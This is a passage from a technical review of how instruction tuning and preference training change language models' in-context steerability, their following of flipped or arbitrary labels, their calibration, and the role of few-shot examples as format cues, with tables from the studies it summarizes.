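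Gupta and colleagues also attribute most of the models' errors on coin flips to poor priors and few to faulty updates. That fits a shift in the starting point, although the two versions of Llama differ greatly in forgetting, which is a difference in updating. The evidence that tuning moves the starting point is fairly good, but whether the slope stays the same is unsettled.

### Training a model toward one side

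In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) increased the training pressure step by step and tracked in-context steerability. This is a model's ability to override its prior and follow something different specified in the prompt. Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, arranged along six dimensions of cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the answers reflect different attitudes to uncertainty.

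For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, making twelve copies per model and method. They kept about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

The default measure is how often a model picks the trained side under a neutral prompt. To test steerability, the prompt describes one side as a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and tells the model to answer by it. To test recognition, the prompt gives the same description, but the model only has to identify which answer expresses it. A question counts toward steerability or recognition only if the model gets it right for both sides. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1 on the test questions, including a later repair step.

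| | Before training | After SFT toward one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability fell to 27% after only 48 of roughly 1,400 training updates. The loss was just as complete on work and family questions, which the models had never seen in training, so they had learned to favor a value and not just particular answers.

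Steerability fell further when regularization was weaker, as the derivation predicts. Dierking and colleagues varied 1/β, which is larger when regularization is weaker, and the constant is proportional to it. In the DPO runs, steerability stayed above 80% when 1/β was 0.5 and fell below 25% when it was 20, where the constant should be 40 times as large. Steerability also declined faster at higher values of 1/β in the multiple-choice tests of RLHF.

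SFT models that almost never picked the opposing option when told to could still argue for that side in their own words. The researchers removed the answer options and had an AI judge rate the responses on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. When asked to argue against their training, the final SFT models averaged 5.1, compared with 6.3 before training. After RLHF, free-text steerability depended on the length of training and not on β. It even ended lower with 1/β at 10 (4.3) than at 1,000 (5.4), although the theory predicts that a larger 1/β makes steering harder. The models trained with 1/β at 10 had drifted in other ways, putting only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters. They are therefore a poor test of the theory, but these scores don't support it.

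### Can't or won't

A model that ignores a request for the other side may be unable to tell which answer fits the request, or it may recognize that answer and still choose its default. Dierking and colleagues found the first problem much more often than the second. When a model failed the recognition question, steering rarely worked.

A model that guessed independently for each side, however, would get both right 25% of the time, and one that always chose the trained side would never get both right. The final recognition score of 11% is below guessing, which suggests a bias toward one answer more than an inability to tell the two apart. A large constant bias toward A on any prompt that offers A and B would make a model fail the recognition question even if it still represented the difference accurately.

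The repair step fits this reading. Dierking and colleagues trained the final SFT versions of Llama-3.1 further, using only recognition questions about both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability were both above 90%, which would be surprising if the models had to relearn the values from scratch. The default mostly survived, staying on the trained side for at least 92% of questions in ten of the twelve models, though it fell to 35% in the model trained to favor short-term over long-term goals. In the derivation's terms, the preference for A was no longer a constant, because it now applied to neutral prompts and mostly disappeared from prompts that named a view.

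Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, training toward one group's views raised recognition from 13% to 33%, while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

### An objective with a target mix of views

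Recognition training restores access to the other side but leaves the default narrow. To widen the default, Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to the RLHF objective for the KL divergence between the model's mix of views and a target mix specified by the developer. At the optimum, the penalty changes only how often each view appears, and responses within a view keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF.

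In a simple case, all responses on one side earn the same reward, and both the reference model and the target are evenly split. Calling the weight of the new penalty κ, the constant becomes

```
gap / (β + κ)
```

With a gap of 0.6, a β of 0.1 and a κ of 1, the constant drops from 6 to 0.55, and the odds in favor of A drop from 403:1 to 1.7:1. Lowering β further can't raise the constant above 0.6, whereas in ordinary RLHF it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

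The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses an AI judge to rate each sampled response on a scale between the two sides. It pools the ratings across all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target, so a model could satisfy it by answering each question one-sidedly if the sides balanced out overall. In two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the mix of views on one dimension closer to the target while the reward pushed the model's views on another dimension to one side. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether models trained this way remain steerable.

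### From descriptions to examples

Dierking and colleagues steered models by describing a principle and never showed them answers that followed it, so their results are only indirect evidence about examples. Each new example adds evidence, so ten examples might overcome a preference that a one-sentence description could not. The results also may not carry over to examples because Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different attention heads, and training could disrupt one set but not the other.

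Researchers could test this directly with the same checkpoints. For models trained with different values of β, they could put 0 to 32 answers from the opposing side in the prompt and record the log-odds of the next answer. If preference training only adds a constant to the log-odds, the curves should have the same shape and differ in height in proportion to 1/β. If it also weakens the effect of each example, the curves for the more heavily trained models should be flatter.

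## Tests of whether examples can override what a model already expects

Ordinary few-shot prompts are a poor test of whether a model learns from its examples. If movie reviews carry the expected labels, a model can ignore them and still answer correctly. Researchers therefore use examples whose content the model couldn't have guessed. Some change the labels so that they contradict their usual meaning or have no meaning. Others use information that pretraining can't supply, such as one person's earlier survey answers.

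### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) altered the labels in seven classification tasks, including classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They put 16 examples per class in each prompt and tested on 100 items from each dataset.

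The flipped-label test used the six tasks with two classes. It reversed the labels on a growing share of the examples but scored answers against the true labels, so low accuracy means the model is following the examples. A model that normally gets 80% right would drop to 20% if it followed fully flipped labels perfectly, and would stay at 80% if it ignored them. Flipping half of the labels makes them random, a case the next section covers.

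The main comparison is between PaLM, a Google base model with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. When every label in the examples was flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, meaning it gave the flipped answer 69% of the time. Flan-PaLM's accuracy did not fall below chance at any size. Small models generally hardly reacted to the flipped labels, and GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance.

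In another test, the real labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar", much like the arbitrary symbols that Pan and colleagues used with base models, and Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM. The smallest model gained the most, 9.6 points, which nearly brought it level with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthened both the learning of new mappings and the reliance on what labels mean, but strengthened the reliance on meaning more. The inference is reasonable, because flipped labels put the two in conflict, and models followed the labels' usual meaning more often after tuning. The log-odds line described in the previous section seems to have shifted more than flattened. Meaningless labels start near even odds, so better results with them suggest that each example counts for at least as much as it did before tuning. But the line for familiar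 labels could have flattened too, if a tuned model gives full weight to evidence about "foo" but less to evidence about "negative".

Jerry Wei and colleagues report that the accuracy of text-davinci-002, which they list as an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when they flipped all the labels. But Wei and Zhou's (2023) summary of the same work for Google's research site, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gives nearly identical figures for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for code. If text-davinci-002 is the correct name, at least one instruction-tuned model reversed its answers very well, and Flan-PaLM's failure may come from its particular tuning data. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 directly because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between them.

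Pretraining alone makes flipped labels hard to follow. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models on 100 random selections of data for each task. The models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the normal ones. Instruction tuning therefore adds to an already strong prior.

### Symbol tuning

In most instruction-tuning data, the instruction and the labels both indicate the task, so a model has little need to learn it from the examples in the prompt. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 classification datasets, with no instructions and with arbitrary symbols in place of the labels. Each prompt had 2 to 10 examples per class, and the symbols came from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, words and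 strings of letters.

The tests used 11 datasets that had not appeared in either round of tuning, with symbols that were also new. Random guessing would score 42.4% on average. The flipped-label tests used the two-class datasets and flipped the test answers as well, so a higher score there means the model follows the examples.

| Flan-PaLM size | Real labels and an instruction, before and after | Symbols and no instruction, before and after | Gain on flipped labels |
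|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% | 26.5 points |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 33.7 points |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% | 34.0 points |

Symbol tuning improved Flan-PaLM's performance on flipped labels, which is striking because the training data contained none. But Flan-PaLM started far below chance, and its average after symbol tuning was still not significantly above chance. That is about as good as the original PaLM, or somewhat better, so symbol tuning mostly restored the ability lost in instruction tuning. The symbol-tuned models did follow flipped labels well on a few datasets, including one that separates subjective from objective sentences.

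Most of the improvement came within 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, whereas the two smaller models had been instruction-tuned for 40,000 steps. The improvement also carried over to tasks unlike the training data, such as working out from four examples that a rule removes the last element of a list. Accuracy on these list problems rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. This suggests the models had become better at using examples in general.

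The smallest model lost 6 to 7 points on prompts with real labels, so it may have learned to follow examples partly by paying less attention to what words mean. Mixing in ordinary instruction data could fix this. A mixture with only 16% symbol data produced most of the effect on arbitrary labels, but the ability to follow flipped labels kept rising with the share of symbol data, so adding instruction data would limit that ability.

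### Small models and inverted labels

More recent open models have the same difficulty. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, giving them up to eight examples with inverted labels. The main result was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. Krishna Kumar concludes from this that models of this size cannot learn to reverse their labels from a prompt.

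That zero is uninformative because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible. Even a model that followed the inverted labels perfectly would score zero, so the rate can't show whether the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the eight models, did any better than the tuned one.

How often answers matched the inverted labels is a more useful measure. On a standard set of movie review sentences, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B was right 90.4% of the time without examples. With eight inverted examples, it gave the correct label 47.4% of the time and the inverted label 52.6%, so the examples cancelled the prior without reversing it. In topic classification, which has more than two labels, the model gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the inverted one 20.8%. More than a third of its answers matched neither, which looks more like confusion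 than a choice between two rules.

It is not known whether more examples would move these models further from their priors. On sentiment, one inverted example lowered scores by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered them by more than 40, but the experiment did not test more than eight. In the PaLM experiments, prompts for tasks with two classes had 32 examples. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, which favors the usual meaning of the labels. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's: eight examples were not enough to reverse a strong prior in a model of this size when the instruction favored that prior.

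Some tests challenge what a model expects without changing the meaning of any word. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses altered images in which the usual answer is wrong, as it would be for a picture of a dog with five legs. The examples show that the answer depends on what is in the picture. Separate tests with abstract shapes and with placeholder names check how much of any improvement comes from learning the task format. According to the title, examples can help in this setting, which may be easier than one that redefines words because the model only has to give up its usual guess.

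### Fine-tuning on the task itself

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on few-shot prompts from a single task, computing the loss on every answer in the prompt, and then tested it with examples from the same task in its prompt. In one task, the model has to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the correct answer is "No" when the steps lead back and "Yes" when they don't.

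Gemma 2 27B did very badly on the flipped version with prompting alone, and much better after fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. With fewer than ten training examples, fine-tuning without examples in the prompt seemed to have an advantage. This was because the model trained this way hadn't yet learned to solve the problem and was guessing, while the others worked out the right answer and then failed to reverse it. Telling the model during both training and testing that all answers were flipped also raised accuracy considerably.

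Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt also helps with unfamiliar procedures. In one task, the model reads a string of 20 binary digits and gives the running parity, "Even" or "Odd", at each position. With 300 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemma 2 27B barely reached 2% accuracy. Fine-tuning alone needed about 100 examples to reach 100%, while fine-tuning with examples in the prompt needed about 30.

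Symbol tuning aims to make a model better at tasks it has never seen, whereas this method produces a separate model for each task, so the two are hard to compare even on the same data. On the 11 datasets that Wei, Hou and colleagues used, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma reached 84.3% with ordinary labels. The symbol-tuned 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored about the same, but Gemma had trained on each dataset.

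### Predicting what one person will say

Flipped-label tests are artificial, because users rarely want a model to call a good review negative. A more practical case is a user who supplies a few old emails so that the model can write new ones in the same style. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in-context steerability for the ability this requires. The paper contrasts it with capability elicitation, which uses examples to bring out a skill or knowledge the model already has.

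Spectrum Suite measures steerability with more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In one task, the model sees how a person answered some questions in the World Values Survey and predicts that person's next answer. Other tasks involve someone's film ratings, haiku from one collection, or numbers drawn from a random distribution. The model could not know the answers to these tasks in advance.

The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each output, they recorded the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the real output given the earlier ones. When the set of possible answers was small, they also recorded whether the model's top choice was right. They averaged these results over different numbers of examples, from 1 to 21 for the survey. They ran the same experiment on eight ordinary capability datasets, including science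 questions and reading comprehension. Each comparison in the table is between the two versions of one model on one task.

| Tasks | Measure | Comparisons | Tuned version worse | No significant difference | Tuned version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, small set of answers | Accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steerability, free text | Loss | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Capability | Accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

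The counts for both accuracy rows are one short of the totals Sorensen and colleagues give, but this doesn't affect the pattern. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot reply a person preferred, a task close to what preference training teaches.

Many of the differences in accuracy are small. On the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues later held out for testing, tuned models scored between 5.7 points lower and 6.6 points higher than their base versions. On the survey task, Gemma's accuracy was 42.1% before tuning and 40.4% after.

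The capability results are also not enough to support Sorensen and colleagues' conclusion that tuned models can still use examples to bring out what they know. A tuned model that ignored the examples and just answered the science question would also do well. Showing that the model uses the examples would require comparing its performance on the same questions without them. The contrast with Spectrum Suite does show that the tuned models' losses there do not come from a general decline.

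### Checking that the prompt format is not to blame

A tuned model might do badly just because the prompt format is unfamiliar. The base models received plain text with the headings "Description", "Input" and "Output". If the tuned models had received only that, their lower scores could have come from the missing chat template. But with a chat template, a tuned model may try to give a helpful reply when the task is to imitate a particular person.

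Sorensen and colleagues therefore tried three formats with each tuned model:

- the same plain text that the base models received
- a chat in which each example output is an earlier assistant message
- the same chat with a long instruction, explaining that the outputs come from one possibly random process and that the model should produce only the next output

They kept whichever format worked best for each tuned model, which was plain text for Llama and detailed chat for Gemma and Qwen. The base models had only one format, so this selection favors the tuned models. If the tuned models still do worse, an awkward prompt is less likely to be the reason.

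The researchers chose one format per model, not one per task, and a fourth format might have worked better. The chat formats also left Qwen3's reasoning section empty. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and it might predict a person's next answer better if it first worked through that person's earlier answers.

### Why loss can rise while accuracy barely changes

Gemma's loss on the World Values Survey task rose from 1.50 in the base version to 4.10 in the tuned version. The geometric mean probability it gave to the person's real answer therefore fell from about 22% to 1.7%, but accuracy fell by less than two points.

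Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while loss depends on how much probability the real answer gets. Suppose that a question has four options, and that people like this one choose the first option 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities and a model that gives the first option 97% and the others 1% each will both be right 40% of the time. Their losses are very different:

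```
spread-out model:   −(0.4 × ln 0.40 + 0.6 × ln 0.20) = 1.33
confident model:    −(0.4 × ln 0.97 + 0.6 × ln 0.01) = 2.78
```

The confident model incurs a large loss in the 60% of cases where the person picks something else. Its overall loss is higher even if it has learned as much from the examples about which answer is most likely as a less confident model has. A rise in loss is therefore good evidence that a model has become overconfident, but weaker evidence that it uses examples badly.

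Calibration measures this overconfidence directly. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right. Tuned Gemma's average error on the survey task was 0.223, against 0.015 for the base version. The tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base versions in all ten comparisons, but the tuned Llama was better calibrated on four of the five tasks. On tasks with a small set of answers, the tuned Gemma and Qwen also had higher losses than their base versions in all 50 comparisons, while the tuned Llama had higher losses in 11 of 25 and lower losses in 3. Damage on this scale seems to depend on how a developer tunes the model.

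### Training on many outputs from one source

The training method, also called Spectrum Tuning, uses the same kind of data to teach steerability. It starts from the base model and works as follows:

1. Take a description of a task, followed by many examples from one source in random order. In a fifth of cases, leave out the description.
2. Compute the loss only on the outputs and their end markers, and not on the description or the inputs. If there is no description, skip the first output too, since nothing in the prompt indicates what it should be.
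3. Update the weights, and go through the whole dataset only once.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. In one task, the description is a request for a random country in Asia, and the outputs are a shuffled list of Asian countries. A model that always answered "Japan" would have a very high loss on most such lists. The model can lower its loss on later outputs by using the earlier ones, which may show, for example, that a person tends to disagree with statements about tradition. Training on the data only once keeps the model from memorizing particular answers.

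Sorensen and colleagues tested the Spectrum Tuning models on tasks from sources kept out of training. On multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in 3 comparisons, tied in 10 and declined in 2. On free text, Spectrum Tuning tied with the base model in 28 cases, did better in 4 and did worse in 1. The trained models also had the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases. Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly improved how well the probabilities fit and had little effect on which answer ranked first.

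Coverage improves more. For 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, such as naming a chemical element or a car brand, the researchers sampled 100 outputs and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives the average over the three model families.

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
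| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, the base models mostly produced invalid text, and adding three examples fixed much of that. The instruction-tuned models produced valid answers more than 70% of the time but kept repeating them, and the examples helped these models much less.

Spectrum Tuning also made models better at matching a known spread of answers, such as how a country's population responded to a survey question. It improved on the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. Sorensen and colleagues write that the instruction-tuned models were further from the target than the base models on every task. In their own figures, however, the instruction-tuned Llama was closer than its base model on a task about random draws from an urn.

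Despite these gains, Spectrum-tuned models lack much of what makes an assistant useful. On a test of following precise instructions, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41%, about the same as the base model's 44%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 81%. The experiments cover only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

When the researchers computed the loss on only the last output instead of every output, the number of distinct valid outputs from a description fell from 36.7 to 17.1, while steerability hardly changed. Training on the last output alone is closer to how InstructGPT's few-shot training items worked.

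### Three possible explanations

Sorensen and colleagues offer three reasons why instruction tuning might reduce steerability, but test none of them. Instruction tuning may create priors so strong that examples can't easily override them, train too hard on tasks with one right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. These explanations are compatible, since the last two describe training that could have caused the strong priors.

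The results with flipped and meaningless labels are consistent with tuned models having strong priors, since these models learned well except when the examples contradicted their priors. Each example may also have less influence on a tuned model. The averages in Spectrum Suite can't show whether this is true because they combine short and long prompts, but a plot of loss against the number of examples could.

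Another experiment by Sorensen and colleagues suggests that the ability to use examples survives instruction tuning. They applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models as well as base ones. On multiple-choice tasks, the instruction-tuned models' loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. Symbol tuning and the recognition training by Dierking and colleagues also restored lost behavior fairly quickly. These methods differ enough that it would be surprising if they had all taught the models a missing skill from scratch.

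The evidence on single-answer tasks is mixed. Sorensen and colleagues also trained base models on about 3,900 sequences of ordinary capability questions, in the Spectrum Tuning format. On the same scale, the loss on steerability tasks fell from the base models' 1.19 to 1.03, the same drop as with an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data. So training on questions with one right answer need not harm steerability. It did reduce variety in one setting: with three examples, the number of distinct valid outputs fell to 21.2, about the level of the instruction-tuned models. With a description added, the number was 39.5, close to the 40.8 from the Spectrum Suite data. However, this training run was short, and the proposed explanation is about training too hard.

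Dierking and colleagues trained models heavily on questions with two reasonable answers, rewarding only one, and steerability fell sharply. The models came to favor the side they were trained on even when they had originally favored the other. But this training created a strong prior and a single right answer at the same time, so the results can't show which of them reduced steerability.

Overfitting to benchmarks is the hardest explanation to assess. All eight capability datasets are well-known public tests, and developers may have tuned their models with such tests in mind. That could account for some of the gains on them, and testing the models on newly written questions would show how much. Overfitting alone doesn't explain why a model would get worse at predicting survey answers.

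Sorensen and colleagues suggest measuring steerability at checkpoints saved after SFT and after reinforcement learning, much as Karouzos and colleagues did for output diversity. This would show when steerability declines. To find the cause, researchers would also have to vary the training data within a stage, for instance by giving some questions a single answer and others the full range of answers people give.

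## Examples as cues to output format

Unlike the survey tasks, most few-shot tasks are ones the model can already do, such as labeling a review, and the examples may only show it what an answer looks like. If so, wrong labels in the examples should do little harm, and a sentence describing the format should work as well as the examples.

### What random labels leave intact

The idea that examples cue output format predates chat assistants. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in few-shot prompts with random ones. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and most of the benefit of having examples remained.

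They then changed other parts of the examples:

- Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source cost 3 to 16 points in most setups.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input.
- Listing only the inputs or only the labels, with no pairing, left models about where they were without examples, or worse.

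One of the six models, MetaICL, is an early relative of instruction-tuned models. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on many tasks laid out as few-shot prompts. Random labels lowered MetaICL's performance by less than a point. In classification, its standard version kept 95% of the gain from examples even when the examples paired random sentences with randomly chosen real label words. Min and colleagues suspect that this kind of training teaches a model to use whatever is easiest to pick up, such as the layout, and to ignore the rest. Symbol tuning avoided this by using arbitrary labels.

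Random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses the labels in its examples. On the Bayesian account, correct and flipped labels shift the odds between tasks in opposite directions. Sixteen random labels in a two-class task include about eight of each, so they roughly cancel out and leave the model with its prior. A model that took full account of every label would therefore also do well with random ones. Making every label wrong is a better test. In that test, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain in classification, while the base model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points.

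### Splitting the gain into three parts

Min and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, so their models could not give an invalid answer. An assistant usually writes free text, and a script then has to find the label in it. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the gain from examples comes from making answers valid.

They call an answer valid if it gives a permitted label in a form that the script recognizes. An answer can fail by naming something outside the label space, such as "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative. It can also express a permitted label in a format the script doesn't recognize, such as "none-entailment" for "non-entailment". Comparing the answers to each item with and without examples gives three quantities:

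- **Label space** is the number of right answers gained when items move from outside the label space to valid, minus the number lost when items move the other way.
- **Label format** is the same count for answers in an unrecognized format.
- **Discrimination** covers items with a valid answer both times. It is the number that go from wrong to right, minus the number that go from right to wrong.

Dividing each by the total number of items gives its contribution to accuracy, and the three contributions should add up to the whole change. Suppose a model labels 100 movie reviews, and with examples in the prompt all its answers are valid:

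| Answer without examples | Reviews | Right without examples | Right with examples | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 70 | 60 | 61 | Discrimination, +1 |
| Outside the label space ("mixed") | 20 | 0 | 14 | Label space, +14 |
| Unrecognized format ("thumbs up") | 10 | 0 | 9 | Label format, +9 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 84%, but only one of those 24 points comes from judging reviews better.

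Long and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets, with five randomly chosen examples per prompt. They left out two hate-speech datasets for Llama 2 because its safety training interfered with the answers. The table gives average contributions in percentage points.

| Model | Label space | Label format | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
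| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Discrimination near zero does not mean that the examples left valid answers alone. In ChatGPT's case they corrected 13% of them and spoiled 10%.

The label-space gains are large partly because the prompts without examples didn't list the permitted labels, so nothing in them ruled out an answer like "neutral", which counted as wrong. When Long and colleagues added a sentence listing the labels, ChatGPT's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 73.6%. Examples alone brought it to 72.9%, and both together to 73.4%. The sentence could also replace the examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and Mistral, which did about as well with either, but not for Llama 2, which reached 63.2% with the sentence and 73.9% with the examples.

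The discrimination figure for ChatGPT is probably too low. On one dataset of possible paraphrases, examples raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 71.9%, a gain of 36 points. Without examples, 88% of its answers were valid, so newly valid answers can account for at most 12 of those points. At least 24 must come from discrimination, but the decomposition gives only 9.5.

The choice of examples also matters. When Long and colleagues picked examples that resembled the new input, instead of random ones, discrimination improved in all four models. When they picked similar examples only from classes other than the correct one, ChatGPT's average accuracy fell to 17 points below its accuracy with no examples. Those examples were labeled accurately, so the model was apparently copying the labels of similar inputs and not just their format. Part of the loss may have occurred because the correct label never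 appeared in these prompts and the model took the labels it saw as the only options.

### Worked solutions in math prompts

Examples for math problems often include the reasoning as well as the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that, for recent models, these examples mainly align the output format rather than teaching a method. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the GSM8K school math problems and on MATH, a set of high school competition problems.

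Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box. But common evaluation software for GSM8K takes the last number in the response. In one case the model correctly boxed 6 and the software recorded 12. The examples all ended with the boxed answer, so a model that copied their layout would put its answer last.

When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the boxed answer, accuracy without examples rose above every few-shot result. That comparison was unfair because it used the new script only for prompts without examples, but the main experiments used it for all prompts. For each question, the researchers retrieved eight solved problems from the training set by one of seven methods, which included choosing at random, choosing the most similar questions or the solutions with the most steps, and balancing similarity against variety. The stronger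 models usually did no better with examples than without. When the number of examples varied, the few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points.

Their evidence about format comes from blanking out parts of the examples while still using the original script. Accuracy fell when they blanked the questions, and fell further when they also blanked the solutions but kept the closing phrase "So the answer is". When they blanked everything, accuracy returned to its level without examples, so the closing phrase helped even with no solution before it.

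In those runs, however, the instruction told the models to put the answer in a box, while the script extracted it from somewhere else. Examples helped by getting the models to put the answer where the script could find it. Once the script was reading the box, examples made little difference. A more exact conclusion is that examples added almost nothing when the prompt already specified the format and the models could already solve the problems.

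Worked answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally made better examples than the traditional ones, though they beat using no examples in only a few settings. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, usually did little harm.

Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models tend to ignore the examples, citing the low attention weights on that part of the prompt, but their error counts suggest otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, and only 91 problems were wrong both times. Adding the examples changed the result on 183 problems, or 14% of the test, with 92 becoming right and 91 becoming wrong. Any change to the prompt might have caused some of these differences, and a control with eight irrelevant passages could measure how many.

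Older and weaker models, including Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, did improve significantly with examples even when the evaluation script read the boxed answer, so format cannot explain their gains. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples supplied reasoning steps these models struggled to produce themselves. Some reasoning models, by contrast, do worse with examples than without.

### How an answer script creates or hides a gain

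If unreadable answers count as wrong, measured accuracy is the share of answers the script can read multiplied by the accuracy among those answers. Examples can change either factor. In the first hypothetical case below, they change only the share of readable answers. In the second, they make the model better at the task but lower that share.

| Case | Prompt | Readable | Right among readable | Measured accuracy |
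|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gain | No examples | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| False gain | With examples | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| Hidden gain | No examples | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Hidden gain | With examples | 80% | 75% | 60% |

The GSM8K script made a related error. It read the wrong number, which can cause a right answer to be scored as wrong without any sign of failure.

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to sort news articles into four topics. Their first script understated few-shot performance because it failed more often as they added examples, and a better script raised one of the measured scores about threefold. Even so, the model did worse with examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91 without examples, 0.64 with two and 0.79 with five. The score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.86 with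 one example but fell to 0.55 with eight. The test used only 200 articles from one dataset. Two examples can also show at most two of the four permitted topics, which may have misled the larger model.

The share of answers a script fails to read varies widely between models. On one set of science questions, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a standard script failed to read 98% of one small model's answers but almost none of the answers from many others. Reporting the share of readable answers next to the accuracy is a sensible precaution. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of shortened prompts and answers, goes further and withholds any accuracy gain if the script could read less than 95% of the baseline answers.

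Examples don't always make answers more readable, either. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave far fewer unreadable answers to bar exam questions when the prompt included an example. But in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), three examples raised the share of answers in an acceptable format for only 12 of 20 instruction-tuned models. If examples mainly showed models the format, they should have improved this measure most reliably.

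### Tuned models that fall behind without examples

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuned models needed examples more than their base models did on GSM8K. This is the opposite of what we would expect if post-training teaches a model to answer questions directly. Each model made 20 attempts at each problem and got credit if any of them was right (Pass@20). All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

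| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
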